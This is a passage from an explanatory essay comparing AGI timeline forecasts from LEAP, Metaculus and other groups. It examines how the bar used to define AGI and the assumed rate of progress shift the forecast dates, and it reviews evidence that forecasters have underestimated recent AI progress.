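A forecasting panel that uses a stricter definition gives a much later date. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters," people with excellent forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. In this survey, AGI means a commercial system that outperforms the 90th percentile of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labor would cost.

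The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. To find when the overall chance reaches 50%, we need the year by which 62.5% of the conditional forecast has come true, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. That is halfway between the 50% and 75% marks, or about 2057. (This is only approximate, since it combines medians from different questions.)

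Forecasts from different groups don't line up neatly with how demanding their bars are:

| What AI has to do | Who made the forecast | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the easier Metaculus conditions | Metaculus users, July 2026 | 2027 |
| Beat people at every cognitive task | Participants in a forecasting exercise for 2025 | 2030 |
| Meet the harder Metaculus conditions | Metaculus users, July 2026 | 2030 |
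| Beat people at every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Beat 90% of professionals at most non-physical work | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Beat people at every occupation | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

The 2030 date for every cognitive task comes from AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That date is 20 years earlier than LEAP's, although the bar is on paper at least as hard because it allows no exceptions. Much of the difference comes from who made the forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the participants in that exercise as, roughly, junior AI professionals who expect human-level AI by 2040. LEAP recruits more widely, and its question also requires a majority of the panel to agree that AGI exists, which could take a while even after someone builds it.

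Two people who give different dates for AGI may be using the same bar but disagree about how fast AI is improving.

### Turning a change in the bar into years

To see what the bar does by itself, we have to hold everything else fixed. Suppose two people measure AI on the same scale and agree about how fast it is improving. Then

shift in date = change in the bar ÷ progress per year.

*A Definition of AGI* scores AI systems out of 100 across ten abilities. GPT-4 scored 27 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 57 in August 2025, a gain of about 12 points a year. At that pace, raising the bar for AGI from 50 points to 100 moves its date by about four years, from the beginning of 2025 to early 2029.

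The imaginary system that only writes essays had 21 points on the most generous count. Going from 21 to 100 would take between six and seven years, far less than the 35 or 112 years in the 2016 survey.

A date based on a straight line through two scores is unreliable, though, because two scores can't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, and some points on this scale are harder to earn than others. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, for example, but the working memory score had risen only from 2 to 4 out of 10. At that rate it would reach 10 in late 2032, almost four years after the date for the total. The score for storing long-term memories was 0 both times, so the formula divides by zero and gives no date.

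The average pace of improvement is a less reliable guide to the date for the highest bars. A system can reach 50 points with many different mixtures of strengths, so the average pace is a fair guide to when that will happen. To reach 100, it needs full marks in every ability, so the date depends on whichever ability improves most slowly.

Abilities can also improve suddenly. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, OpenAI's models went from under 1% to 62.7% within a few months, using the same standard software. Extrapolating from the earlier scores would have put a good result many years away. If researchers find a way for models to keep learning, the memory score could jump just as suddenly.

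Some bars don't fit on this scale. Full automation of labor, for example, includes physical work, and in 2023 researchers expected it to take 17 years before AI could install the wiring in a new house. Higher scores in mathematics or memory would bring that closer only indirectly, by helping engineers build better robots.

For bars that share a scale, faster progress brings the dates closer together. If AI gained 25 points a year instead of 12, it would cover a 50-point difference in two years instead of about four. If it gained only 4 points a year, that would take more than twelve years. Progress might also accelerate along the way. If AI gained 12 points in the first year, 18 in the second and 27 in the third, it would cover the 50 points in about two years and nine months.

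The definition therefore matters more to someone who expects progress to stall than to someone who expects it to be fast. The gap between the two Metaculus questions has shrunk, as it would if forecasters had come to expect faster progress, although they may have changed the date for the harder question for other reasons.

### Whether forecasters expect too little

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did so by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who had been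 more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, but they had reached 94% by September.

LEAP's own forecasts show the same thing on a smaller scale. In the spring of 2026, its experts estimated how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR reported just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

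In the exercise for 2025, whose participants already expected human-level AI soon, the median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. But this group, too, underestimated how fast revenue would grow.

It seems reasonable to treat the AGI dates from the LEAP survey and the July Metaculus figures as somewhat late, partly because both predate Astra. Alexander warned against such corrections in 2023, because people who distrust a forecast usually adjust it in whichever direction they already favored, and the forecasters have often allowed for their own biases. Todd's scores weaken that objection, since they are a measurement of the error rather than a guess.

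How late is much harder to judge, and it probably depends on the bar. Todd's results are strong evidence about bars made of exam questions, where forecasters have been wrong by years, but weaker evidence about whole occupations. On research mathematics, models went from roughly a third of the score Todd expected to an almost perfect one. In the same year, Astra completed less than half of a test of routine office work, so a forecaster who expected progress in mathematics much too late may still be right about office work.
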